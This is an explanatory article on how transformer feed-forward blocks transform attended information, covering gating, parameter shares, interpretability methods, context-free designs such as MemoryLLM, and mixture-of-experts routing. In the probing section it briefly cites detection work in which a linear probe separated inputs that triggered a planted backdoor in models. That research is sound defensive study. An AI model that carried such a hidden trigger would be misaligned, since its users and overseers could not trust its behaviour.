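# How transformer feed-forward (MLP) blocks turn attended information into new representations

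## How a transformer layer works: attention, the feed-forward block and the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and it is now the dominant design for them. The network takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

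Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block, often called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms that information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, broadly describes attention as routing and combining information across positions, and feed-forward blocks as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

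### One token, one layer

In the sentence "She sat on the river bank", the last token is "bank". The model starts by looking up a vector for this token, a list of d numbers, where d is fixed for the whole model. At this stage the vector doesn't depend on the words before it, so it is the same whether "bank" means a riverside or a place that lends money.

Each attention block and feed-forward block then computes another vector of length d and adds it to the running total. This total, which researchers call the residual stream, equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, and each token position has its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which the components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. A feed-forward block working on "bank"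 can respond to the word "river" only if attention, in this layer or an earlier one, has brought information about "river" into the stream at "bank".

Two equations describe what one layer does to the stream at one position:

x_mid = x + Attn(LN(x))

x_out = x_mid + W_out σ(W_in LN(x_mid))

The vector x is the residual stream as it enters the layer, x_mid is the stream after the attention block adds its output, and x_out is the stream after the feed-forward block adds its output. The next layer takes x_out as its x. Attn is the attention block, which also uses the streams at earlier positions, although the notation doesn't show them. W_in and W_out are learned matrices. W_in has d_ff rows and d columns, and W_out has d rows and d_ff columns, where d_ff is the width of the hidden layer, typically several times d. The nonlinear function σ is applied between the two matrices, to each of the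 d_ff numbers separately. Many models also add learned constants called biases, but Llama and OLMo don't, and these equations omit them.

LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each. Early transformers normalised the output of each block, whereas modern ones normalise the input, and models such as Llama 2 use a simpler version, RMSNorm, that doesn't subtract the mean (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). With either version, the block's output depends on the proportions among the numbers in the stream and hardly at all on their overall size. Normalisation changes only the copy of the stream that goes into the block, and the block's output is added to the original stream.

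### What attention brings

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own small matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn the normalised stream at a position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process "bank", a head computes the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at every position up to and including "bank". (A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results; it is large when the vectors point the same way.) The head divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and a softmax converts them into positive weights that sum to one.

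The head's output at position i is then a weighted average of transformed vectors:

head(i) = Σ α_ij W_O W_V LN(x_j), summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here α_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, and the matrix W_O maps the short value vector back to length d. The block adds the outputs of all its heads. If one head at "bank" has a weight of 0.8 on "river", most of what it adds there is a transformed copy of the stream at "river". Because the sum includes j = i, a head can also use the stream at "bank" itself.

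The attention weights depend nonlinearly on the text, but the head only normalises the content and multiplies it by a matrix, W_O W_V, that is the same for every text. The feed-forward block therefore does most of the nonlinear processing of that content.

### The feed-forward block as a sum over neurons

The matrix form of the feed-forward block hides a simpler structure. Write x̂ for LN(x_mid), w_k for row k of W_in and o_k for column k of W_out. Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector, so the output of the block is

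W_out σ(W_in x̂) = Σ σ(w_k · x̂) o_k, summed over k from 1 to d_ff

Each term in this sum is one neuron's contribution. The dot product of the neuron's input weights w_k with the normalised stream x̂ is its pre-activation, which σ turns into its activation. The activation scales the neuron's output vector o_k, and the scaled vector is added to the stream. Researchers call the dot product "reading" from the stream and the addition "writing" to it.

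The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of 3 adds three times its output vector, while one with a pre-activation of −2 adds nothing. Later models replaced ReLU with smoother functions, GELU and Swish. GELU multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Swish multiplies z by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of z that runs from 0 to 1. Both resemble ReLU for large inputs but dip slightly below zero for small negative ones.

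Suppose that a neuron's input weights point partly along the direction that represents the word "bank" and partly along the direction that represents what attention brings in from "river". Its pre-activation is largest when the residual stream contains both, and its output vector could then add information that neither provided alone, such as the idea of sloping ground beside water. The block applies the same neurons at every position and doesn't move information between positions.

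### Gated blocks

Most current models use a variant in which every neuron takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought this design to transformers from earlier work on gated linear units. The version called SwiGLU computes

W_out (Swish(W_gate x̂) ⊙ (W_up x̂))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* uses plainer letters for the matrices. The names gate, up and down projection, the last for W_out, appear in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) and elsewhere. For one neuron, with gate vector g_k and input vector w_k, the contribution to the stream is Swish(g_k · x̂) (w_k · x̂) o_k.

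Shazeer compared the variants in models with equal numbers of parameters and equal computation. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU, which uses GELU in place of Swish. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, although SwiGLU was by then standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

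A gated neuron can have a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron cannot. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that when g_k · x̂ is strongly positive and w_k · x̂ strongly negative, the product is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. They also note that reversing the signs of both w_k and o_k leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of its output vector can be interpreted only together with the sign of its activation. Studies of gated models usually need a single number per neuron, and *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the product of the two readings, which is the number that enters the final matrix.

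The word "value" has several unrelated meanings here. In attention, a value is the vector W_V LN(x_j) that a head averages. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compare the feed-forward block to a memory, so they call a neuron's input weights its key and its output vector its value. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) uses "value stream" for the ungated reading in a gated block. None of these meanings refers to human values such as honesty or fairness, which people have in mind when they ask whether a model's values can be changed. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, prefer "output vector" for the neuron because "key" and "value" were already used in attention. Using that term for neurons, and "value vector" only for attention, leaves "value" on its own to mean human values.

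### Where the parameters are

Feed-forward blocks are often said to hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters, a figure that comes from a count given by Geva and colleagues. In a standard layer, the attention heads together have four d by d matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, with 4d² weights in total. The feed-forward block usually has a hidden width of 4d, so W_in and W_out have 4d² weights each. Together they have 8d² weights, which is two thirds of the 12d² total. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, d is 1,024 and the hidden width is 4,096, so each layer has about 4.2 million attention weights and 8.4 million feed-forward weights.

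The count excludes the table of token vectors at the start of the model and the matrix that produces predictions at the end, so "two thirds of the layers' weights" would be more exact. It also assumes the standard design. Gating adds a third matrix, but Shazeer kept the total at 8d² by cutting the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in the test model. Without that cut, the total would be 12d².

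Other changes raise the share further. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads use the same key and value vectors, which makes W_K and W_V smaller. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 replaces the feed-forward block with many parallel ones and sends each token through only a few of them. The table gives the share for some simple cases.

| Layer design | Attention | Feed-forward | Feed-forward share |
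|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, hidden width 4d | 4d² | 8d² | 67% |
| Gated, hidden width cut to 8d/3 | 4d² | 8d² | 67% |
| Gated, hidden width 4d | 4d² | 12d² | 75% |
| Standard, with W_K and W_V at a quarter of full size | 2.5d² | 8d² | 76% |
| Eight standard feed-forward blocks in parallel | 4d² | 64d² | 94% |

In the last case, the layer uses only some of its stored weights for each token. If each token passes through two of the eight feed-forward blocks, feed-forward weights make up 80% of the weights used.

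### Directions and features

A direction is a vector in the residual stream's space that stands for some property. The dot product of the stream with that vector measures how strongly the property is present. A neuron's input weights are one such direction, and its output vector is the direction it adds to the stream.

The idea is useful because many properties seem to correspond to directions. In the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state it, a model's activations are approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property in the text. They think the evidence better supports a weaker form, in which this holds for only some concepts. Simple linear methods work for a wide range of properties, but researchers have also found representations that lie on curved surfaces or depend on nonlinear interactions.

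Barez and colleagues use the broader term "feature" for any geometric structure in a model's activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. A feature is usually a direction, often spread over many neurons. Models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap (superposition). For this reason, some researchers train a transcoder, a wider and sparser imitation of a feed-forward block whose units are easier to interpret. Finding one direction for a concept does not show that it is the only one. For example, a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request may capture only part of how the model represents refusal.

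Ferrando and colleagues argue that the nonlinearity σ gives a reason to study single neurons. Without σ, a feed-forward block would output W_out W_in x̂. One could rotate the hidden layer by any matrix R and undo the rotation in the next step, W_out R⁻¹ R W_in x̂, which would change every hidden unit but leave the output the same, so individual units would have no special status. Because σ acts on each unit separately, the rotation no longer cancels out, and single neurons are more likely to be interpretable on their own. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, where features may lie along any direction.

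### Four ways to test what a component does

Probing means training a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict a property from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or the classifier may have picked up something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with that of a probe trained on random labels, which shows how much a classifier can achieve through flexibility alone. A probe can be enough if the goal is only detection. They cite an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used a linear probe on models with a planted backdoor, and it separated inputs that triggered the backdoor from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

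Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with its average, and measuring what gets worse. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses ablation in GPT-2 to study induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Replacing the activations of the 1,000 neurons most strongly connected to these heads with their averages reduced the model's gain from repetition by 19.5%. Because removing any 1,000 neurons could do damage, the paper also tested random sets of neurons with the same size and distribution over the layers. The median loss for these sets was 0.1%.

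A large drop shows that the behaviour depends on the component, at least in the altered model. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied this effect in four models that had to judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron accounted for 52.7% of the margin between the right and the wrong answer. Many later components opposed that neuron's signal even in the intact model, and their opposition weakened as the signal did. On this account, what looks like compensation is a reduction in opposition that was already there. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 responded linearly to the signal's strength, and 52 of those opposed it. The result also undermines comparisons between ablations, because setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average remove different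 amounts of signal, and the amount varies with the prompt.

Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and copies a component's activity from one run into the other. For example, a researcher can take the output of a feed-forward block at "bank" in a sentence about a river, insert it into a sentence about savings, and see whether the predicted continuation changes. If it does, that output carries information relevant to the difference between the two prompts. The method cannot reveal anything about what the prompts have in common, and the researcher has to choose which layer, component and position to copy. Even if the prediction does not change, the component may still carry relevant information, since the same information may travel by several routes.

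Steering adds a direction to the residual stream, or rescales neurons, while the model runs. A common method averages the activations over texts that show a behaviour, subtracts the average over texts that do not, and adds a multiple of the difference to the stream. If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction has a causal influence on it. This does not show that the model relies on the direction without steering, because the added vector may affect several features at once or produce the behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction found with one set of texts, or in one model, may fail with another.

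## What a feed-forward neuron reads: attended information against the token itself

The residual stream at "bank" is the sum of the token's own vector, what attention has brought in from "river" and other words, and the outputs of all earlier feed-forward blocks. A neuron's pre-activation is a dot product with this sum, so we can calculate how much each part contributes to the pre-activation.

### Splitting the pre-activation

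The vector x_mid is the sum E + A + M, where E is the token's starting vector, A is everything that attention blocks have added at this position (including the one in the current layer), and M is everything that earlier feed-forward blocks have added. In GPT-2, E also includes a vector for the token's position, which the model adds at the start. Llama and Qwen bring in position inside the attention blocks instead.

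Layer normalisation makes the split slightly more complicated. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so one can apply it to E, A and M separately. The learned scale multiplies each coordinate by a constant, which one can fold into the neuron's input weights. The learned offset always adds the same amount to the pre-activation, so it becomes a bias. With w̃_k for the adjusted input weights, b_k for the bias, and E, A and M now standing for the centred vectors, the equation that Knittel and Pfister use becomes

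w_k · x̂ = (w̃_k · E + w̃_k · A + w̃_k · M) / Z + b_k

Z is the standard deviation of the whole stream and cannot be split into a separate part for each term. If an earlier block adds a large vector in a direction orthogonal to the neuron's input weights, Z grows and all three terms shrink.

Suppose Z is 1, the bias is −3, earlier neurons contribute nothing, and "bank" itself contributes 1.5. In the river sentence, attention contributes 2, so the pre-activation is 0.5 and a ReLU neuron is weakly active. In a sentence about savings, attention contributes −0.5, so the pre-activation is −2 and the neuron adds nothing. The neuron adds the contributions from token and context, then applies σ to the total. A gated neuron computes two such sums and multiplies the results.

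Only the E term comes purely from the token. The A term can also include information about the token, because a head may attend to the token's own position, and the M term comes from earlier neurons that may have responded to the token, the context or both. The split therefore gives the token's direct contribution exactly, but it doesn't separate the rest into token and context contributions.

We can split A and M further into contributions from individual components. M is a sum of output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An attention block's output has the same form, because the block joins the heads' averaged value vectors into one list of numbers and each number multiplies a fixed column of W_O. So every upstream component s, whether a neuron or a number in this list, has a fixed output vector u_s and an activation c_s that depends on the text. Each component contributes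 c_s (w̃_k · u_s) / Z to the pre-activation.

### Attention heads that trigger particular neurons

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used one part of this sum to link attention heads to neurons. They measured how much a head activates a neuron by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. To make the results easier to interpret, they chose neurons whose output vectors closely match the embedding of one token, so that an active neuron raises the probability of that token. In GPT-2 Large, they studied 40 such neurons in each of the last five layers, using the 20 prompts that activated each neuron most strongly.

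Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head contributed to the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". One head activated the neuron for "number" in rankings ("debuted at number one"), and another activated it for identification numbers ("passport number").

Such clear cases were not typical. GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active and then used it to classify new prompts. Its average score on GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would score about 0.5. Removing a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active, but the effect was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may do the same job or take over when one is missing.

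### How many inputs a neuron depends on

Knittel and Pfister asked how many upstream components one needs to reproduce a neuron's activity. They rank the components for each neuron k with the score

R(s, k) = (w̃_k · u_s)² Var(c_s / Z)

A component's score for a neuron is the variance of its contribution to the neuron's input across texts. The score is low if the component's output vector is nearly perpendicular to the neuron's input weights, as it is for most pairs. It is also low if the component's activation hardly varies, because the average activation is then a good substitute for the actual one. The score requires no training, only the model's weights and activation statistics from sample texts.

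To test the ranking, they kept the real activations of the top components, replaced all others with their averages, and compared the resulting pre-activation with the original. They did this for every neuron in four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. One measure was the correlation between the two pre-activations. Another was the AUROC, the probability that a case in which the neuron was actually active (above 0.5) gets a higher reconstructed pre-activation than a case in which it wasn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

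With 10% of the upstream components, both measures were high in all five models. With 5%, the AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers. A random selection did much worse. Even with 25% of the components, its AUROC in the middle layer was only about 0.7 to 0.86, depending on the model. In three of the GPT-2 models, alignment alone gave almost as good a ranking as the full score, but in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen a good ranking also required the variance.

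These small percentages still cover many components. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 33,792 earlier neurons and 9,216 attention dimensions upstream, so 5% is about 2,150 components. Fewer of them matter for any given token, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. When Knittel and Pfister also averaged out all but the most active 5% of upstream activations in each layer, the results barely changed. If a neuron depends on 10% of the upstream neurons and 5% of those are active on a given token, about 0.5% of the upstream neurons influence it on that token.

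In the first layer, by contrast, keeping just 1% of the upstream components, about eight attention dimensions in GPT-2 Small, reduced accuracy only slightly. The test always keeps the token and position vectors intact, so neurons in this layer must depend mainly on the token and its position. In GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen, neurons in later layers also made almost no use of the first attention block.

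Neurons in later layers draw disproportionately on the layers just before them. In Qwen, neurons rely more on attention outputs than in GPT-2, particularly in the early and middle layers. But the test never removes the token's own vector, so it cannot show how much neurons in these layers still depend directly on that vector. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) finds that in GPT-2 Medium, context rather than the token determines when a block's nonlinearity is needed.

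Small errors in individual neurons could add up across a model, so Knittel and Pfister applied the selections in all layers at once and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error per token (lower is better). Perplexity hardly changed at moderate levels of sparsity. Their neuron-specific ranking lost its advantage over keeping the most variable components when the share of components kept fell to between 10% and 5% for the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen. The test is harder for Qwen because its blocks are gated, so the selection restricts both readings of each neuron.

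These results show that the selected components are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. A different or smaller set might work equally well. The models are also small, and the statistics come from a single collection of texts.

### Models whose feed-forward blocks never see the context

A more drastic way to find out what context contributes is to train a model whose feed-forward blocks never receive any. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, did this at Apple. In their design, the attention blocks work as usual, but every feed-forward block reads the token's starting vector x_0 instead of the current stream:

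x_out = x + Attn(x) + FFN(x_0)

Each block has its own layer normalisation, which helps training. For the token "bank", a given block adds the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or savings, and only attention distinguishes the two meanings. One can therefore compute every block's output for every token in advance and store them in a table. For the largest model, with 24 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the table takes up 12.6 GB.

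The table below compares perplexities after training on 50 billion tokens. "Active" parameters exclude the feed-forward blocks that the stored table replaces.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 737M | 737M | 19.73 | 25.49 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.93 | 27.26 |
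| Conventional | 265M | 265M | 23.19 | 32.22 |

At equal total size, taking context away from the feed-forward blocks raises perplexity by 12% on C4 (web text) and by 18% on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). Even a MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters does worse than the conventional model with 737 million. The context-free blocks still help, however. The 737M MemoryLLM beats a smaller conventional model that has slightly more active parameters than it does, and on C4 it closes about a third of the gap between that model and the 737M conventional one.

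Jaiswal and colleagues also reduced the output of all feed-forward blocks in a trained 1B MemoryLLM to see which tasks this affected most. Halving the output cut accuracy from 36% to 11% on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and from 52% to 32% on ARC-Easy (school science questions). Accuracy fell only from 70% to 68% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and from 52% to 50% on Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The researchers conclude that the blocks matter more for recalling stored knowledge than for reasoning.

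The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the raw numbers. Winogrande has two answer options and the model started close to chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. LAMBADA is also an odd test of recall, since its passages were chosen so that people need the wider context to guess the last word. The comparison between ARC-Easy and PIQA is more convincing, because the model was well above chance on both.

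When feed-forward blocks were removed one at a time, the conventional model's perplexity rose most for early and late layers. In MemoryLLM, the damage was concentrated in the first few layers, and removing a middle block had little effect on any of the eight tasks. The results differ partly because removing a block from a conventional model changes the input of every later block, while MemoryLLM's remaining feed-forward blocks still read the same x_0 and produce the same outputs. MemoryLLM's later blocks may also be partly redundant, since they receive the same input as the first.

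#### Giving some of the context back

Flex-MemoryLLM, a compromise design from the same paper, splits each feed-forward block into a context-free part, which still reads only the token, and a linear map that reads the residual stream. The linear map gets d², 2d² or 3d² of the block's usual 8d² parameters, and the context-free part gets the rest.

The gap between the designs narrowed with a larger linear part and with longer training. With a linear part of 3d², the 1.2-billion-parameter model came close to its conventional counterpart after training on 150 billion tokens, using 704 million active parameters instead of 1,208 million. It also beat the conventional 737-million-parameter model.

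The linear part has no σ, so it cannot respond to a combination of token and context the way the neuron for "bank" does. It still recovers most of the loss, which suggests that, at this scale, much of what feed-forward blocks contribute to average prediction requires either no context or only a linear function of it. Ordinary models may not divide the work this way, because a model trained under this restriction can learn to do more with attention. Perplexity also averages over many easy tokens, which could hide a large loss on the few that depend on a nonlinear combination.

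*STEM* (2026) keeps more of the ordinary block, replacing only the W_up reading of a gated block with a table lookup for the token. The gate still reads the stream. A neuron's contribution is then Swish(g_k · x̂) t_k o_k, where t_k is a stored number that depends only on the token and the layer. Context can thus scale what the token supplies, or switch it off. At 350 million and 1 billion parameters, models built this way were up to 3–4% more accurate than conventional ones, especially on tests of knowledge and reasoning. So at least one of the two readings can apparently leave out context without reducing accuracy.

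Ordinary blocks can also have too little information about the token. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) compared the streams of a conventional 1B model at pairs of tokens that occur in similar contexts, such as "their" and "there", "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or the years 1847 and 1851. The two streams stayed close together until the last few layers, which makes it hard for a feed-forward block to treat the tokens differently. If the streams are at most δ apart, and the block can magnify a difference by at most a factor of L, its two outputs are at most Lδ apart. If the correct outputs are C apart, the block must be wrong by at least (C − Lδ)/2 on at least one of the tokens.

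The measured distances probably overstate the problem, because they are absolute and the block normalises its input. Two short vectors can be close together and still point in clearly different directions. Even so, adding a direct lookup of the token at every layer, alongside the ordinary feed-forward block, improved predictions for both rare and common tokens. The lookup tables also add parameters, so some of the gain may come from extra capacity.

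### Layers that run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel

Some models, including GPT-J and Google's PaLM, compute both blocks of a layer from the same input:

x_out = x + Attn(LN(x)) + FFN(LN(x))

This lets the hardware run more of the computation at once, but a feed-forward block cannot use what attention brings in within the same layer. In the equation for the pre-activation, A then includes only the attention outputs of earlier layers. "River" can still affect a neuron at "bank", but only from the next layer on. In the first layer, A and M are both zero, so the feed-forward block depends only on the token, and on its position if the model adds a position vector. MemoryLLM also adds the outputs of the two blocks in parallel, but its feed-forward blocks receive no context at any depth.

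### What the router reads in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts layer, context can influence which neurons run. The layer has several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token. The router multiplies the normalised residual stream by a matrix with one row per expert and picks the experts with the highest scores. The stream at that point includes attention's output, so the selection may depend on the token, the context or both.

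The 2024 paper on OpenMoE, an early open mixture-of-experts model, concluded that routing depends mainly on the token. Newer models don't fit that description well. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and recorded which experts OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used for it. The two sets of experts were largely the same in the first layer but overlapped less in later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE was undertrained.

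*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in expert choices at each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token. The model wrote 851 programs from one prompt asking for a sorting function in C. The table gives the number of experts that two positions share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Random choices would give about 0.016. Two programs count as equivalent if they compile to identical machine instructions with optimisation switched off.

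| Layer (of 40, counting from 0) | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

In the first layer, the same token in different programs shares between six and seven of its eight experts, and different tokens share one or two. By layer 14, these figures are about five and three. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that context dominates in the middle layers, but their numbers don't support so strong a conclusion, since the same token still has more than twice the overlap of different tokens there. The difference between the two same-token columns is a clearer sign of context, growing from 0.12 in the first layer to 0.16 at layer 20 and 0.22 at layer 38. All the programs came from one prompt, so the contexts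 were unusually similar, and more varied texts would probably show a larger effect.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, tested six models on about two million tokens of varied web text. They split the residual stream into the part the router can read and the part it cannot. A router with 64 experts computes 64 dot products, so it can respond to at most 64 directions, and anything perpendicular to all of them has no effect. The readable part carried little information about the token in the middle layers and more in the first and last layers.

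Some of the contrast between the two parts is expected, because the unreadable part has many more dimensions. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the router can read at most 32 of the stream's 2,880 dimensions. But this difference cannot explain why the readable part carries less information about the token in the middle layers than at either end, since the readable part's size hardly changes with depth. Ye and colleagues also followed the colon through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that it took different paths through the experts depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in Python code.

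This need not contradict the high same-token overlap in the sorting programs. A token usually has the same function each time it appears in those programs, so a router that responded only to function would still send it to mostly the same experts.

Context also helps to predict what an individual expert responds to. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) had a language model describe each expert of gpt-oss-20b and tested how well the description predicted when the router would choose that expert. Descriptions based on features of the stream, which can reflect both token and context, scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens the expert usually receives. On average, the 20 features that best predicted an expert's use fell into about 11 groups by meaning, so even a good description of an expert is usually a list of loosely related cases.

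## What the nonlinearity adds that attention does not

Suppose the current token is "Bridge" and attention has brought in "Golden Gate" from the words before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this case to illustrate how a feed-forward block combines two features into a third. Let a be 1 if the stream contains the "Bridge" direction and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for "Golden Gate". A neuron that reads both directions with weight 1 and has a bias of −1 computes ReLU(a + b − 1).

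| a ("Bridge") | b ("Golden Gate") | Pre-activation | Activation | Best affine fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The neuron is active only when both features are present. Its output vector can point in a third direction, which represents the landmark rather than bridges in general.

No affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can do this. Any affine function of a and b has the form f(a, b) = pa + qb + c, so

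f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) = (p + c) + (q + c) − c = p + q + c = f(1,1)

If f is zero in the first three rows of the table, it must also be zero in the fourth. Stacking affine maps doesn't remove this constraint, because the result is still affine. The last column of the table gives the closest affine approximation when all four cases are equally common. This approximation is largest when both features are present, but it also responds to each feature alone.

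A gated neuron can detect the conjunction without a bias. If its gate reads a and its other input reads b, its activation is Swish(a) × b, which is 0.73 when both are present and zero otherwise. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) attributes the success of gated blocks to this multiplication. Gated blocks build functions from quadratic pieces, which fit smooth curves better than the linear pieces ordinary blocks use. For functions of one variable, doubling the number of parameters cuts the error to a quarter with an ordinary block and to an eighth with a gated one.

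### Attention is nonlinear too

The proof applies to attention only if the attention weights are held fixed. In practice the weights depend nonlinearly on the text, and Beckmann and Queloz note that this makes heads selective too. Suppose a head's query at "Bridge" matches the key at "Gate", while the queries of other tokens don't. The head then copies "Golden Gate" only if the current token is "Bridge", so its output already depends on the combination of "Golden Gate" and "Bridge".

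A head can even reproduce a feed-forward neuron exactly, as Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*. They add a constant bias token to the text and let each position attend only to itself and to that token. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation and o its output vector. The attention score is 0 for the position itself and −z for the bias token, so the softmax gives the position a weight of 1/(1 + e^−z), the sigmoid of z. The head multiplies this weight by z o, and the bias token contributes nothing, so the head outputs Swish(z) o, which is what a Swish neuron adds to the stream.

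Each such head replaces only one neuron. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each layer, so replacing them all this way would take 3,072 extra heads per layer.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, proved more generally that two layers of attention, combined with linear maps, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. Their proof divides the range of a ReLU-like function into evenly spaced values and uses the softmax to select the nearest one. The construction must first expand the sequence to more columns than it has tokens, using a linear map that ordinary heads don't have. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the attention required to a single head in a single layer.

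These theorems concern what attention could compute with suitable weights and enough size. In a trained model, the advantage of the feed-forward block is that it needs few parameters for each nonlinear unit. Each layer has thousands of separate units, each with only two or three vectors of weights.

### Rank collapse

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, without feed-forward blocks or skip connections. (A skip connection adds a block's output to the stream. Without one, the output replaces the stream.) They proved that the vectors at all positions rapidly converge to the same vector as layers are added. This is called "rank collapse" because the matrix whose rows are these vectors approaches rank 1. The theorem is sometimes taken to show that transformers need feed-forward blocks for a more basic reason, to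 prevent this collapse, but the networks it covers also lack skip connections.

The theorem tracks the spread r, the distance between this matrix and the nearest one with identical rows. Let H be the number of heads per layer, d_qk the length of their queries and keys, and β an upper bound on the size of the heads' weight matrices. With c = 4βH/√d_qk, the spread after L layers satisfies

√c r_L ≤ (√c r_0)^(3^L)

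If √c r_0 is 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, to 0.002 after two and to less than 0.00000001 after three. If √c r_0 is above 1, the theorem does not guarantee collapse, although Dong and colleagues observed it well beyond the range the theorem covers.

The exponent grows as a power of three because attention mixes similar tokens more evenly. Two positions can attend differently only through a part of the attention scores that is proportional to the square of the spread. These differences in attention then act on token vectors whose own differences are proportional to the spread, so the new spread is proportional to the cube of the old one.

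Adding feed-forward blocks to this network changes the bound only slightly, multiplying c by λ, the largest factor by which a block can magnify the difference between two inputs. A large λ slows the collapse or puts the network outside the range where the theorem applies. But a feed-forward block applies the same function at every position, so it cannot separate two vectors once they are identical.

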